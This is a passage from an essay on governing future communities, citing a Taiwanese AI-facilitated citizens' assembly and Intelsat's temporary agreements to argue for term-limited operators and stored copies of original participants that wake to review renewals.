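A recent assembly in Taiwan offers a modest precedent. *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* describes how 447 citizens, representative of the population, discussed online scams at 44 virtual tables. AI systems transcribed the discussions, helped facilitate them and combined the proposals, and the final package won more than 85 percent support across party lines. People who had not been selected could still help set the agenda online. But voters largely agree that scams are bad, whereas members of an assembly supervising reflection might disagree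 about whether an operator had failed at all. If an AI summarized their complaints, it should be a different system from the one they were complaining about.

Operators' appointments should also be temporary. Forethought recommends requiring major new institutions to get fresh approval after a fixed period, which could be measured in years or in computation used. Computation would suit the fast communities better, because a 20-year term could let an operator oversee 20,000 years of their history. Forethought's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

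Each time an operator's appointment expires, the assembly can replace the operator, but the assembly may have drifted too. The founders could have copies of the original participants wake automatically before each renewal, with access to all records and the power to demand a public hearing. Several institutions would have to store those copies, since a corrupt operator would want to keep them from waking.
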